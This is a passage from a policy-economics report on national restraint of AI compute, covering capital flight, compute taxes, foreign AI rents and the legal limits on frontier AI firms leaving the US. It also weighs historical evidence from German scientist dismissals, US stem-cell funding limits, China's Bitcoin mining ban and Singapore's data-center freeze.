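Governments can also hold capital by force. As thezvi points out, capital controls exist, and powerful countries can impose their will on weaker ones. In the same post, thezvi dismisses most threats by technology investors to leave as bluffs. Opponents of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, said it would destroy the state's AI industry, but thezvi thinks it would have had no practical effect. Wealth taxes are the exception, because people who would have to pay them do leave and take their capital with them. thezvi follows the industry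 closely, but these claims are judgments rather than measurements.

### Whether a country that falls behind can catch up

In the past, a society that restrained technology could adopt it later and still catch up. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had a lot of underused labor and could make it productive by importing equipment and know-how. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up growth to end once capital can replace labor. Income per person in each country would then stay roughly proportional to the capital per person it started with.

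This would make a pause much more damaging. In an earlier example, one country froze its compute while another increased its own by 20 percent a year and had six times as much after ten years. If the first country then lifted the freeze and matched that growth rate, the other would still have six times as much compute a century later.

Two things could narrow the gap. If the return on capital falls as capital accumulates, as in Albrecht's model, investors will earn more in a country with little capital. Some will return, though they will keep much of the income. The country's residents could also have invested abroad during the freeze, for example through their pension funds, and brought the income home. Natural resources would help less. Even if the poorest countries owned all of them, Trammell and Patel think it would probably be a long time before those countries received more than 5 percent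 of world income. In practice, foreigners own many of those resources, including about half of South Africa's.

Their most worrying claim for a group of restraining countries is that the country attracting the most capital might become too strong to punish. Tax havens are easy to pressure today because their small populations keep their economies small. In 2010 the United States threatened a 30 percent tax on payments to foreign banks that did not report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. If growth came from capital alone, a haven could outgrow the rest of the world combined and then threaten any country that tried to sanction it.

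The time other countries would have to respond depends on how fast the haven grows. A haven that begins with 1 percent of the world economy and doubles every year, while everyone else grows by 3 percent, overtakes the rest of the world in about seven years. At 30 percent annual growth, it takes about 20 years. Larger powers could act well before then if they agreed to, and thezvi expects them to get what they want for as long as they remain the major powers. Trammell and Patel have only a faint hope that AI will make such agreements easier by catching violations sooner and making promises more credible. A small state that restrains technology would depend on the larger powers to act, and one of them might be the country attracting the capital.

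### Taxing compute

The dispute over compute taxes is partly about whether they would drive compute abroad. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, advise against relying on these taxes at first, mainly because businesses use compute to produce other things. A tax on it therefore discourages useful investment even if no compute moves abroad. While people still consume most of what the economy produces, Korinek and Lockwood would rather tax AI services that consumers buy, for example through a value-added tax that exempts businesses. They would also tax rents, which are profits above what an owner needs to make an investment worthwhile.

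They see a larger role for compute taxes in a later economy, in which autonomous AI systems own most of the capital and use much of the output for their own purposes. A tax on human consumption would then miss most of what the economy produces. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate on the AI systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 percent. A more patient society has a lower discount rate, so it would tax less and let the capital grow.

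The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes any compute tax. In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, it argues that such a tax would send investment abroad without slowing AI worldwide. ITIF says AI companies are already looking for sites in Brazil and Mexico because American policymakers are resisting data centers. That suggests companies will consider moving, but they were reacting to limits on building rather than a tax, and ITIF doesn't estimate how much investment a tax of any given size would drive away.

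ITIF also denies that governments need the money. Labor now receives about 57 percent of American income, and ITIF calculates that this share would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. Over the past 73 years, the share has fallen by about 0.1 percent a year. But machines couldn't do most cognitive work during those years, so the record is weak evidence about what happens when they can.

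Korinek and Lockwood mostly study taxes as a source of revenue and set aside taxes meant to reduce the harms of AI. A restraining society may instead tax compute because it wants less of it, in which case lower investment is a sign that the tax works. The problem is then how much of the lost investment reappears in another country, and only records of past bans and freezes can help show that.

Workers may end up paying for a tax on capital. Suppose savers insist on earning 4 percent after tax. If the government takes 20 percent of the income from capital, investments must earn 5 percent before tax, so investors drop every project that earns less. Workers then have less equipment, and their wages fall. Albrecht argues that the effect is stronger when machines can easily replace workers, because companies then cut back on capital more sharply when it becomes expensive. A worldwide tax would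 stop capital from moving to untaxed countries, but people could still save less, so some capital would never be created. The tax would lower wages mainly during the transition, since Restrepo's long-run cap on wages doesn't depend on how much capital a country has.

### Rent paid to foreign owners

A country with little compute of its own may still use a lot of AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models such a country, using Britain as the example and assuming a foreign company owns the AI. The company charges much more than the service costs to provide, and its British business sends the difference, or rent, abroad as a license fee. The fee counts as a business expense, so Britain collects almost no corporate tax on it. The model assumes the rent is a quarter of the value that cognitive work adds, or about 13 percent of national output every year.

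The owner can use this money to buy British companies. In the long run, the simulated policies have these effects:

| Policy | Revenue from capital taxes (% of output) | Share of Britain's capital that foreigners own |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on AI or robots | 0 | 69% |
| No such tax, and 80% of AI servers abroad | 0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
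| 30% tax on the license fee, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |

Moving the servers abroad makes no difference in the long run because competition eliminates the profit on hardware, while the owner of the model keeps the rent. A levy on AI revenue in Britain raises the same amount whether the model runs in London or Oregon. Wossnig still sees reasons to have data centers at home, including resilience and extra tax revenue during the transition, when returns on capital are briefly high. But losing the data centers would harm the public finances much less than foreign ownership of the AI would.

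The company can also change where it records its income. When Wossnig allows for this, revenue from a combination of taxes falls from 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output, and the foreign share of capital rises from 34 to 48 percent. Cui attributes this kind of mobility to tax law itself, so governments could reduce it by changing their rules.

Wossnig assumes the size of the rent rather than estimating it. The same taxes still work best when the rent varies from 10 to 40 percent of the value added by cognitive work, but the amounts change a great deal. If the company's pricing power grows with automation, the rent could reach a quarter of output. The 69 percent figure also assumes that the owner spends all of its rent on British assets. If the owner instead takes all of it home as goods, it ends up with no British capital, but Britain's output is about 30 percent lower because less is invested there.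 If the company responds to a tax on the rent by providing less AI, output falls to about 78 percent of what it would otherwise be.

These results make renting foreign AI look worse than in the earlier example, where the supplier charged only what its compute could earn. Here the country also pays extra because of the supplier's market power. Competition from open-weight models could remove that extra charge. In the simulation, foreign ownership falls toward zero as the charge disappears, but the government has nothing left to tax.

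### Why leading AI companies may be unable to leave the United States

Most of this analysis assumes that an owner who wants to leave can. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that this is false for the most advanced American AI companies. Its argument is more about law and politics than economics. To get beyond the US government's reach, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including its models' weights (trained parameters).

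The president can block much of this without asking Congress. Export rules already cover AI chips, and taking a chip out of the country counts as an export even if the company isn't selling it. A law on economic emergencies also lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after finding an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood Research thinks this law would cover both money and model weights. It doesn't think a court ruling against President Trump's tariffs weakens the argument, because tariffs are taxes rather than prohibitions.

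A company couldn't easily leave in secret. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a leading AI company would need to move millions. It could leave its chips behind and start again abroad, but the US government could press chip makers not to supply it by threatening to cut off their access to American equipment and software. The government could also pressure banks, almost all of which want to do business in the United States if they are large, so the company might struggle even to pay its staff.

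The staff could leave, and these measures probably wouldn't stop them from taking their savings. Redwood Research expects that what they remember would not be enough to compete with companies that still had the chips and weights. This reverses the usual picture of talent flight, because people could leave but would have to leave the company's capital behind. A company's threat to move is therefore a poor reason for the United States to avoid regulating AI.

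No company has tested this, and the argument depends on a guess about what a president would do. The government has been fairly lenient about chip exports, and American companies already build data centers in the Gulf. Redwood Research replies that chip exports earn money for American companies and make other countries depend on American technology, while the departure of a leading AI company would do neither. The government can also stop chip exports later, but it would struggle to bring a company back. Its control over model weights looks less certain than its control over chips, because it seems to rest mainly on emergency powers that the president would have to invoke.

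A company could also leave gradually by putting its new data centers in other countries. If chips lose 30 percent of their value a year, keeping the old ones in the country doesn't give the United States leverage for long. Its lasting leverage comes from its influence over who can buy new ones. The Biden administration used that influence to require companies to keep at least half of their compute in the country, but that rule is no longer in force. Redwood Research still expects a strong reaction to even a gradual departure.

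### What a small state could hold

A small restraining country has few of these powers. It can freeze accounts in its own banks and forbid owners to take machines out of the country, but it can't tell the world's chip makers whom to supply. Foreign banks would lose little by ignoring it. If it seized a data center, the chips would lose half their value in two years, and other investors would have a good reason to stay away. A country that supplies an indispensable part of the chip supply chain would be in a stronger position, but it might not be free to use that power as it liked, since the United States has threatened allies to make them enforce American restrictions on chip sales to China.

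Land and electricity give a small state some leverage. Suppose its cheap power saves a data center 10 million dollars a year compared with the next best site. The state can then impose rules that cost the owner up to about that much a year before moving makes sense. Once the data center is running, the owner may put up with more for a while, because the building and grid connection can't move. This extra leverage shrinks each time the chips need replacing.

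If the country wants little compute at home, it has no reason to keep data centers. It needs access to foreign AI on tolerable terms, and it can offer access to its customers in return. Those customers stay in the country when the servers move abroad, so a levy on the AI revenue they generate would reach the foreign owner even if the country had no control over the machines.

The United States treats such levies as discrimination against its companies. Between 2019 and 2021 it investigated digital taxes in countries including France, Italy and the United Kingdom, and it set tariffs of 25 percent in response, then suspended them. Wossnig reports that Canada has since repealed its tax and India has dropped a similar one. If Canada and India gave way, a much smaller country acting alone would probably struggle to keep such a tax. It would do better as part of a bloc like the European Union,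 which has more customers and can retaliate.

A small state could also encourage the use of open-weight models, which would lower the rent without provoking tariffs, though it would still need chips.

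## Historical evidence on scientists: expulsion, war and research bans

Capital may be harder for a country to keep than people, but losing it does less harm if the country can soon replace it. Germany lost many of its scientists and many of its laboratories within twelve years, so the effects of the two losses can be compared. The Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists and political opponents from the universities in 1933, and Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings between 1941 and 1945. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, the economist Fabian Waldinger (2016) studied how each loss affected research in Germany and Austria.

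When a department lost 10 percent of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations and stayed lower for decades. Losing 10 percent of its facilities cut output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. If departments' output followed a bell curve, an average department would fall from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd after losing the scientists, and to about the 48th after losing the facilities.

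### How Waldinger separated scientists from laboratories

Good scientists move to well-equipped universities, and universities buy equipment for good scientists, so comparing strong departments with weak ones would not have separated the effect of scientists from that of facilities. Waldinger needed events that removed scientists or buildings for reasons unrelated to a department's prospects.

A German law of April 1933 ordered the dismissal of civil servants, including university staff, who had a Jewish grandparent. Some exemptions lasted until 1935. By 1940, German and Austrian universities had dismissed 15 percent of their physicists, 14 percent of their chemists and 19 percent of their mathematicians. Losses varied widely, even within a university. Heidelberg lost three of its five mathematicians but none of its six physicists.

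The bombs fell more or less at random within cities. In 1941 only about a fifth of British bombers got within five miles of their destination, and a raid on Karlsruhe and Stuttgart that October also hit 25 other cities. At Dresden's technical university, bombing destroyed all the physicists' facilities but only 5 percent of the chemists'. Göttingen lost 10 of its 16 mathematicians to the dismissals, but its science departments had no bomb damage.

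An earlier and longer version of the study, Waldinger (2012), *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, describes the method. Waldinger followed 105 departments of physics, chemistry and mathematics at seven dates between 1926 and 1980 and counted their papers in leading journals. In simplified form, the output of department d in year t is

$$Y_{dt} = \beta_t D_d + \gamma_t B_d + a_d + y_t + \varepsilon_{dt}$$

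where D is the number of scientists the department lost to dismissal and B is the percentage of its facilities that bombs destroyed. The term a is the department's usual level of output, y captures anything that affected all departments in that year, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. The coefficient β shows how much each dismissal was still reducing output in a given year, and γ does the same for bomb damage. If a coefficient returns to zero, the departments have recovered.

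| | Dismissals | Bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a 10% loss on output in the short run | −0.21 standard deviations | −0.05 standard deviations |
| Recovery | None by 1980 | By 1961 |
| Papers that affected departments lost by 1980 | 9,576 (33.5%) | 1,028 (5.7%) |

The difference in how long the damage lasted is more certain than the difference in its initial size. Errors in the records of bomb damage make its effect look smaller than it was. When Waldinger corrected for them, the estimated effect of losing 10 percent of facilities rose to 0.13 standard deviations for 1950 and was still 0.11 for 1961. Universities also moved bombed-out departments into other science buildings, which hid some of the harm. But by 1970 the bombed departments had recovered on every measure, and some results suggest they did slightly better than the others because of their newer buildings.

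The totals in the table also need some care, because the study compares departments with one another and can't show exactly what Germany lost as a whole. If a brilliant young physicist chose Munich over Göttingen after 1933, Munich gained what Göttingen lost and Germany's total stayed the same.

The laboratories did not recover by themselves either. Reconstruction money went to the bombed departments, and the universities of Bonn, Karlsruhe and Hannover required their students to do up to 1,000 hours of building work. Most universities took until the end of the 1950s to finish rebuilding. A country that loses data centers because it has capped compute would not be trying to rebuild them, so the quick recovery of German laboratories is a poor guide to what would happen there.

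### Why the loss of scientists lasted

Department size alone does not explain the low output. The departments had fewer scientists until 1970, but their output was still low in 1980, when they had returned to normal size. Waldinger also found no sign that the scientists who stayed behind did worse without their colleagues, even among those who had lost outstanding ones.

The main problem was that the departments hired weaker scientists after the dismissals. Each dismissal lowered the average quality of later recruits, measured by citations, by 0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations, and the effect was still present in 1980. At Göttingen, the mathematician David Hilbert had helped to attract the physicist Max Born, who then used his influence to hire James Franck. Born and Franck both won Nobel Prizes. When the university lost both men in 1933, it also lost its means of attracting scientists like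 them.

This also explains why losing a few people did so much damage. Losing a scientist in the top 5 percent reduced a department's output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations in the long run, versus about 0.2 to 0.3 for an average dismissal. The dismissed physicists made up 15 percent of their field but had received 64 percent of its citations.

Departments also lost the people who trained their successors. Students in departments with dismissals became weaker researchers, and German universities often hired their own former students. Almost a fifth of the mathematicians who earned doctorates between 1912 and 1940 and then got a university post in Germany returned to the university that had trained them. The emigration of Soviet scientists after the Cold War similarly harmed the careers of doctoral students who stayed in Russia.

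Waldinger does not model how weak hiring perpetuates itself, but a calculation with round numbers shows how much it matters. Suppose a department replaces a third of its staff every ten years. Let S be the shortfall in the quality of its staff compared with an undamaged department, and let φ be the fraction of that shortfall that its new recruits share. Ten years later the shortfall is

$$S_{\text{new}} = S\left(1 - \frac{1-\varphi}{3}\right)$$

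If φ is zero, the department hires as well as any other, and about 20 percent of the shortfall remains after 40 years. If φ is 0.9 because good people avoid weak departments, 87 percent remains. For buildings, φ is close to zero, since losing an old laboratory doesn't make its replacement any worse.

Most of the damage therefore came from the absence of scientists who would otherwise have joined the affected departments. These departments lost 9,576 papers by 1980, about eight times the 1,181 that the dismissed scientists wrote themselves. Good replacements were available at least for a time after 1945, when scientists from three universities in territory that Germany had lost to Poland and the Soviet Union needed new posts. The damaged departments could have hired the best of them.

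### Whether equipment matters more now

Waldinger warns that some fields now depend much more on expensive equipment, such as particle accelerators, so losing it could do more lasting damage now than in the 1940s. The German data don't help much with this question. Chemists should have suffered more than mathematicians from losing their buildings, but Waldinger found no difference between the fields, perhaps because the estimates for single subjects are imprecise.

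Later research on laboratory explosions and floods suggests that laboratories replace ordinary equipment fairly quickly but struggle to replace things that scientists developed for their own work, such as new instruments or genetically engineered animals (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023, *War and Science in Ukraine*). AI chips are like ordinary equipment in that they are standard products, which a country can replace as long as it has the money and someone is willing to sell them.

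### Ukraine since 2022

Ukraine has also lost both scientists and laboratories since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Ganguli and Waldinger found that Ukrainian scientists published about 10 percent fewer papers in 2022 than in 2021. By early 2023, 22 of Ukraine's top 100 universities had suffered substantial damage, but their output had fallen no faster than that of the others. Ganguli and Waldinger attribute most of the decline so far to the loss of scientists' work rather than the loss of buildings.

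The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than in the German case. Papers often come out a year or more after the research, so losing a laboratory to Russian missiles in the summer of 2022 might have had little effect on that year's total. Emigration alone probably can't explain the decline either, since only 5.4 percent of 535 leading scientists had published from a foreign address. Others joined the army, worked under severe stress or lost their funding, any of which could also reduce output.

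Estimates of how many scientists left Ukraine vary widely. The Ukrainian science ministry put the figure at 10 percent, and a survey in early 2023 at 18.9 percent. *Ukrainian contribution to particle physics* (2025) gives 5.5 percent, with another 6.3 percent relocating within Ukraine. Martial law forbids most men between 18 and 60 to leave, so all these figures understate how many would have left if they could.

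*The publication activity and migration trends of Ukrainian scientists* (2024) reports no notable fall in papers in the social sciences and humanities during the first two years of the war. Women in these fields were free to leave, but few did. But the analysis excludes early-career scientists, and Germany's experience suggests that damage to their training could take decades to show.

Scientists can now also leave a country without leaving their jobs. Nearly a quarter of the productive Ukrainian researchers in the social sciences and humanities listed a foreign institution alongside their Ukrainian one, and nearly 30 percent of all Ukrainian scientists worked remotely at some point. A Ukrainian physicist in Munich might supervise students in Kharkiv by video, an option that a German physicist who fled to Turkey in 1933 did not have. A restraining society could try to keep such ties with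 its emigrants, but it would have to decide whether those still on its payroll may do work abroad that it forbids at home.

Among papers that Ukrainians wrote with foreign colleagues, the share with Russian co-authors also fell by more than 40 percent in a year. The decline could reduce output in fields that relied on Russian work, just as many researchers produced less during the First World War because they lost access to foreign science.

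Ganguli and Waldinger expect some of the emigration to lead to more, because scientists who settle abroad help former colleagues to follow, and few scientists returned after earlier wars. But keeping scientists in their profession can be cheap. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the financier George Soros funded small grants for nearly 30,000 scientists, which persuaded some of them to stay in research.

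### The American limits on stem-cell research

The limit that the United States placed on embryonic stem-cell research in 2001 is a closer parallel to technological restraint than the German and Ukrainian cases, which involve persecution and war. Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, which makes them promising for treating disease, but extracting them usually destroys the embryo. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin and his colleagues first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998.

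On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on human embryonic stem cells only if the cell lines (cultures that laboratories keep growing) already existed. Companies, charities and states could still pay for work on new lines, so this was not a ban. No federal grants had gone to this research before, but scientists had expected more generous rules from the previous administration. Bush had spoken of more than 60 eligible lines, but only 21 were available five years later, and laboratories had grown all of them on mouse cells, which made medical use harder.

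Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much research the country lost. They counted, by country, the later papers that cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells. Science was growing faster abroad than in the United States in most fields, so this count alone would have been misleading. They therefore did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Like human embryonic stem cell research, RNA interference was an American breakthrough of 1998 and had spread abroad at a similar rate, but the new policy did not affect it.

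Their statistical model is more elaborate, but the comparison amounts to this:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{R^{\text{stem}}_{\text{after}} \,/\, R^{\text{stem}}_{\text{before}}}{R^{\text{RNA}}_{\text{after}} \,/\, R^{\text{RNA}}_{\text{before}}}$$

R is the number of American papers per foreign paper. Suppose R was 1 in both fields before 2001, and afterwards stayed at 1 for RNA interference but fell to 0.6 for stem cells. The effect is then 0.6, meaning American stem-cell research was 40 percent lower than it would otherwise have been.

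The actual shortfall was 35 to 40 percent on average. It fell from about 59 percent in 2002–2003 to 29 percent in 2004–2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically significant. Part of the shortfall may reflect growth abroad, since Britain, Israel and several Asian countries were increasing their support for the field. The method also excludes any new line of research that did not build on the original 16 papers.

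The timing suggests that uncertainty caused some of the decline. American output was already about half the expected level in 2001, although the president did not announce the policy until August and papers typically take six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues think that scientists may have held back after the presidential election of November 2000, when they no longer knew what the government would allow. If so, a government can lose research while it is still considering restraint.

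The recovery came mostly from scientists with other options. Researchers at the top 25 American universities had almost fully recovered by 2004, while those elsewhere were still somewhat behind in 2007. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Scientists who used private money had to keep it separate from their federal grants, sometimes by setting up a second laboratory, which only rich institutions could easily afford.

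Other researchers worked with foreign colleagues. Papers with both American and foreign authors fell in 2001 but not afterwards. A scientist in Ohio who couldn't use federal money for a new cell line could plan an experiment with a partner in Israel or Britain, where the rules were looser. State funding arrived too late to have started the recovery, since New Jersey awarded the first state grants only in December 2005.

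For a society that wants less of a technology, this recovery is partly a failure. The government had declined to support research on new embryonic cell lines, but scientists did much of it anyway, with money from other sources or in other people's laboratories. The country may have kept its scientists partly because the policy left them these alternatives.

### How many stem-cell researchers left

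When US stem-cell research fell behind, many people expected the scientists to emigrate. Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem-cell scientist at the University of California, San Francisco, drew a lot of publicity when he left for the United Kingdom in 2001. Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, notes that Pedersen decided to go before the president announced his stem-cell policy and gave political uncertainty as a main reason.

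Few others seem to have followed him. The addresses on scientists' papers show that between 1998 and 2002, American researchers on human embryonic stem cells who moved to another city were about as likely to go abroad as other life scientists who moved. In 2003 more of them went abroad, but the increase soon reversed, and after 2005 they were if anything less likely to go. The 2003 increase is clear when they are compared with researchers on other stem cells, but not with life scientists in general, so there is no conclusive evidence of an exodus.

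These departures are far too few to explain the 59 percent shortfall in 2002 and 2003. Most of it must have come from people who stayed in the country but worked on something else, or who never entered the field. Researchers could switch fairly easily to adult or animal stem cells, which the policy did not restrict. A country can therefore lose most of its output in a field even if few of its scientists leave.

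California gave stem-cell researchers another reason to stay in November 2004, when its voters approved Proposition 71, which promised about $3 billion for stem-cell research over ten years. Lawsuits delayed the first grants until April 2006, but the promised money seems to have attracted researchers before then. Among researchers on human embryonic stem cells who moved to another city, the share choosing California rose from about 5 percent in 2003 to 12 percent in 2006, then fell to about 7 percent, the usual figure for life scientists. Those already in California also became less likely to leave.

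Moves to California rose as moves abroad fell, so the program may have attracted researchers who would otherwise have emigrated. This doesn't show that earlier emigrants returned. The numbers are small, and a move appears in the data only when a scientist publishes from the new address.

Scientists' own statements suggested much greater mobility. In Levine's 2005 survey, 34 percent of stem-cell researchers who ran their own laboratories said they were likely to leave their institution within three or four years. So did 21 percent of the laboratory heads in less controversial fields whom Levine surveyed in early 2006. Working in a state that restricted the research raised a stem-cell scientist's stated likelihood of leaving by about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, after accounting for factors such as age and tenure.

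The surveys are compatible with the record of actual moves. Levine asked about leaving an institution, and most American scientists who dislike their state's rules can move to another state. Respondents could also call a move likely without committing to it. Only about a third of the stem-cell scientists and a quarter of the others responded, and those who were thinking about moving may have been more willing to answer. Among junior researchers, 21 percent of those in stem cells said they would prefer to move to another country, compared with 7 percent in other fields, but many of them had come from abroad.

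A small country that restrains a technology has no equivalent of California, where researchers could continue the work without leaving the country. If Denmark restricted a field, a Danish researcher who wanted to continue would have to emigrate or find foreign partners. The American record probably understates how many researchers would leave under a similar policy there, and more would leave under a full ban on the research.

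The low numbers are also less reassuring given what happened at Göttingen. When a few leading scientists matter most, an average over hundreds of researchers can miss the loss of a single leader such as Pedersen. He may also have drawn away future recruits, who would never appear in data on who moved.

### What AI would have to replace

Before automation, losing scientists was usually worse than losing buildings, because a country could buy new buildings but needed the scientists it had lost to get good new ones. AI could reverse this if a country could buy research capacity whose quality did not depend on who had left. In the earlier calculation, φ would then be zero for research, as it already is for buildings. Replacement would also be faster, since installing chips takes much less time than training a generation of physicists.

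Among other things, AI would have to replace the training of successors, which it could do by teaching students or by doing the research they would have done. Teaching alone might not be enough, because students in a restricted field may choose another subject if they expect to find no work at home, even if they have excellent AI tutors. If AI does the research itself, the country needs fewer successors, and the main cause of Germany's long decline disappears.

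Restrepo's growth model assumes that AI can do this, so it counts only the work that a departing expert would have done herself. The German departments lost about eight times as many papers as the dismissed scientists wrote. In the earlier example, a compute-rich country lost 0.2 percent of its output when a fifth of its experts left. Eight times that loss is 1.6 percent, which is still small. The compute-poor country lost 18 percent, and even doubling that would be disastrous. This comparison is rough, since papers are not economic output, but it shows that a country with little compute has much more reason to worry about successors.

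AI would also have to replace the draw of good colleagues. When Levine asked stem-cell scientists what would matter most in a decision to move, 37 percent of laboratory heads chose the strength of the new institution's network of collaborators, and only 15 percent chose state funding for their research. If AI became as useful a collaborator as a leading scientist, scientists would have less reason to follow one another abroad. They might go wherever they could use the most compute. Losing data centers could then start a decline like the one that losing Born and Franck started at Göttingen, with the best researchers leaving first and good recruits staying away.

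Collaborators matter less if researchers can use foreign compute from home, much as American biologists used foreign laboratories. A country that caps its own data centers but allows access to foreign models might keep most of its scientists. That access would last only as long as the foreign supplier allowed it, whereas an American biologist who lost one foreign partner could look for another.

The other half of the reversal depends on whether a country can replace its equipment. A country that caps compute has ruled out rebuilding, and if it later lifts the cap, nobody may be willing to sell it chips. A country can also lose equipment without any being destroyed, as China did when Bitcoin miners moved their machines abroad. The loss of compute could therefore last longer than the loss of laboratories did, even if AI never fully replaces scientists.

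If Tadepalli is right that many weak AI researchers can't replace a strong one, a country would still need its few best scientists. They would be even more valuable than Hilbert was if they also had to choose the machines' problems and decide whether to believe the answers.

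## Historical evidence on computing: mining bans and data-center freezes

Bitcoin mining is the clearest example of computing equipment leaving a country after its government banned the activity. Miners use specialized computers to compete to add the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public record, and the winner receives new coins. The reward is the same wherever the computer is, so miners look for cheap electricity. For years they did most of their mining in China, where they could find it, until the government banned mining in June 2021.

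### Where the Chinese miners went

Researchers at the University of Cambridge have estimated each country's share of the hashrate, which is the combined computing power of all Bitcoin miners:

| | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% | 21.11% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.84% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.22% |

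Rauchs found in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (2021) that China's share of global bitcoin mining had fallen by almost 30 percentage points before the ban. Some of that drop may just reflect faster growth in other countries, but the ban did not cause it.

Chinese miners were used to moving, since many of them took their machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan every year for the cheap hydropower of the rainy season. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 percent at the start of the season to 61.1 percent at its peak, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1 to 9.6 percent.

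When China banned Bitcoin mining, the world's hashrate dropped by 38 percent in a month. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that this was roughly China's share just before the crackdown, which suggests that Chinese miners all switched off at about the same time. *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022) reports that the hashrate had almost returned to its earlier level by late December and reached a new high in February 2022. The ban therefore reduced mining worldwide for only about half a year. Research that the Centre cites suggests that the ban also worsened Bitcoin's environmental footprint.

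Not all of the growth abroad came from Chinese machines. American hashrate had already risen by two thirds between January and June 2021, so the Chinese miners who moved there joined an industry that was already growing quickly. Mining in Kazakhstan grew quickly and then declined. The country had repeated power outages, a week-long internet shutdown in January 2022 forced miners to stop, and the government raised their taxes.

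Many miners never left China. In January 2022 the country still had 21.11 percent of the hashrate, second only to the United States. The miners who stayed ran small, scattered operations, often with electricity from outside the public grid. Still, the ban removed a lot of mining, since China's share was less than half of what it had been in April 2021 and the network was roughly the same size.

### How researchers located the machines

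Researchers can estimate the world's total hashrate fairly easily from how quickly miners solve Bitcoin's puzzles, but they can't locate the miners this way. To do that, the Cambridge team relied on mining pools, whose members combine their computing power and share the rewards. A pool can see each member's internet address, which usually indicates a country. Four pools, with about 37 percent of the world's hashrate, gave the team their totals by country, and the team treated these as representative of all miners.

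A miner can defeat this method with a virtual private network (VPN), which relays the connection through a computer elsewhere, so the pool receives the wrong address. In August 2021, Ireland and Germany each appeared to have more than 4 percent of the world's mining, although Rauchs found little or no evidence that mining had grown in either country.

VPNs probably also explain why China's reported share jumped from zero in July and August 2021 to 22.29 percent in September. Nobody could have built that much hidden capacity in a month. The Cambridge team thinks many miners had kept working behind foreign addresses, then grew more confident and switched to Chinese relays. Distant relays slow the connection and reduce a miner's earnings, so they had a reason to switch.

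Some of the apparent growth in other countries that summer must therefore have come from Chinese machines that hadn't moved. The 38 percent drop in the world total is more reliable, because a VPN can't hide a machine's contribution to that total.

### Singapore's freeze and the growth of Johor

Singapore's government stopped approving new data centers in 2019 but did not restrict existing ones. It did not publicly confirm the freeze until the end of 2020. In a *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022), trade minister Gan Kim Yong told parliament that the country had more than 70 data centers, with a capacity of about 1,000 megawatts (MW), and had to reconcile their growth with its climate commitments. The trade magazine DCD (2022) reports that data centers used 7 percent of Singapore's electricity in 2020. The government had approved 768 MW of new capacity in five years, up from 307 MW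 in the previous five.

Singapore ended the freeze in January 2022 but then offered only 60 MW, through a pilot program for very efficient data centers. Companies that wanted more had to look elsewhere, and many chose Johor, the Malaysian state across the water. The clearest case of diversion is Bridge Data Centres, which had planned to expand in Singapore. After the freeze blocked that plan, it sped up its expansion in Malaysia and announced a 100 MW campus in Johor.

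AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) puts Johor's gain from the freeze at 35 billion dollars, with investment from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba. That figure is hard to interpret because much of the capacity reported for Johor hasn't been built. In early 2024 the research firm DC Byte (2024) reported more than 1,500 MW, but this included data centers under construction and others in early planning. As of July 2026, Johor planned to reach 7,000 MW, eight times its capacity at the time, so it had only about 875 MW, less than Singapore had in 2021.

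Most of Johor's planned growth is probably new demand that Singapore would never have hosted. By a rough calculation, Singapore would have approved about 150 MW a year at its earlier pace, or 460 MW during the three-year freeze. Approvals stayed tight afterwards, so the loss could be counted over all seven years from 2019 to 2026, which gives about 1,100 MW. This is more than Johor now runs, but less than a sixth of what it plans. Demand for AI might have sped up approvals in Singapore, though the island's shortage of land and power would have limited them.

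Like Kazakhstan, Johor took in computing that a neighbor had turned away, ran into problems, and began to restrict it. Hsiao (2026), in *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands*, reports a forecast that data centers could account for about 40 percent of the state's electricity demand by 2035. Residents have protested, and Johor has banned the types of data center that use the most water. A property analyst told reporters that investors were showing more interest in Thailand.

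Singapore kept its place in the industry. In 2022 a property consultancy ranked it joint second among the world's data-center markets. Cloud companies still wanted to be there because so many networks connect in its data centers, and DCD suggests it could serve as the hub for larger data centers nearby. Owners can also put better chips in old buildings during a freeze on new ones, so a country's computing power can keep growing within the same supply of electricity.

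### The American moratoria of 2025 and 2026

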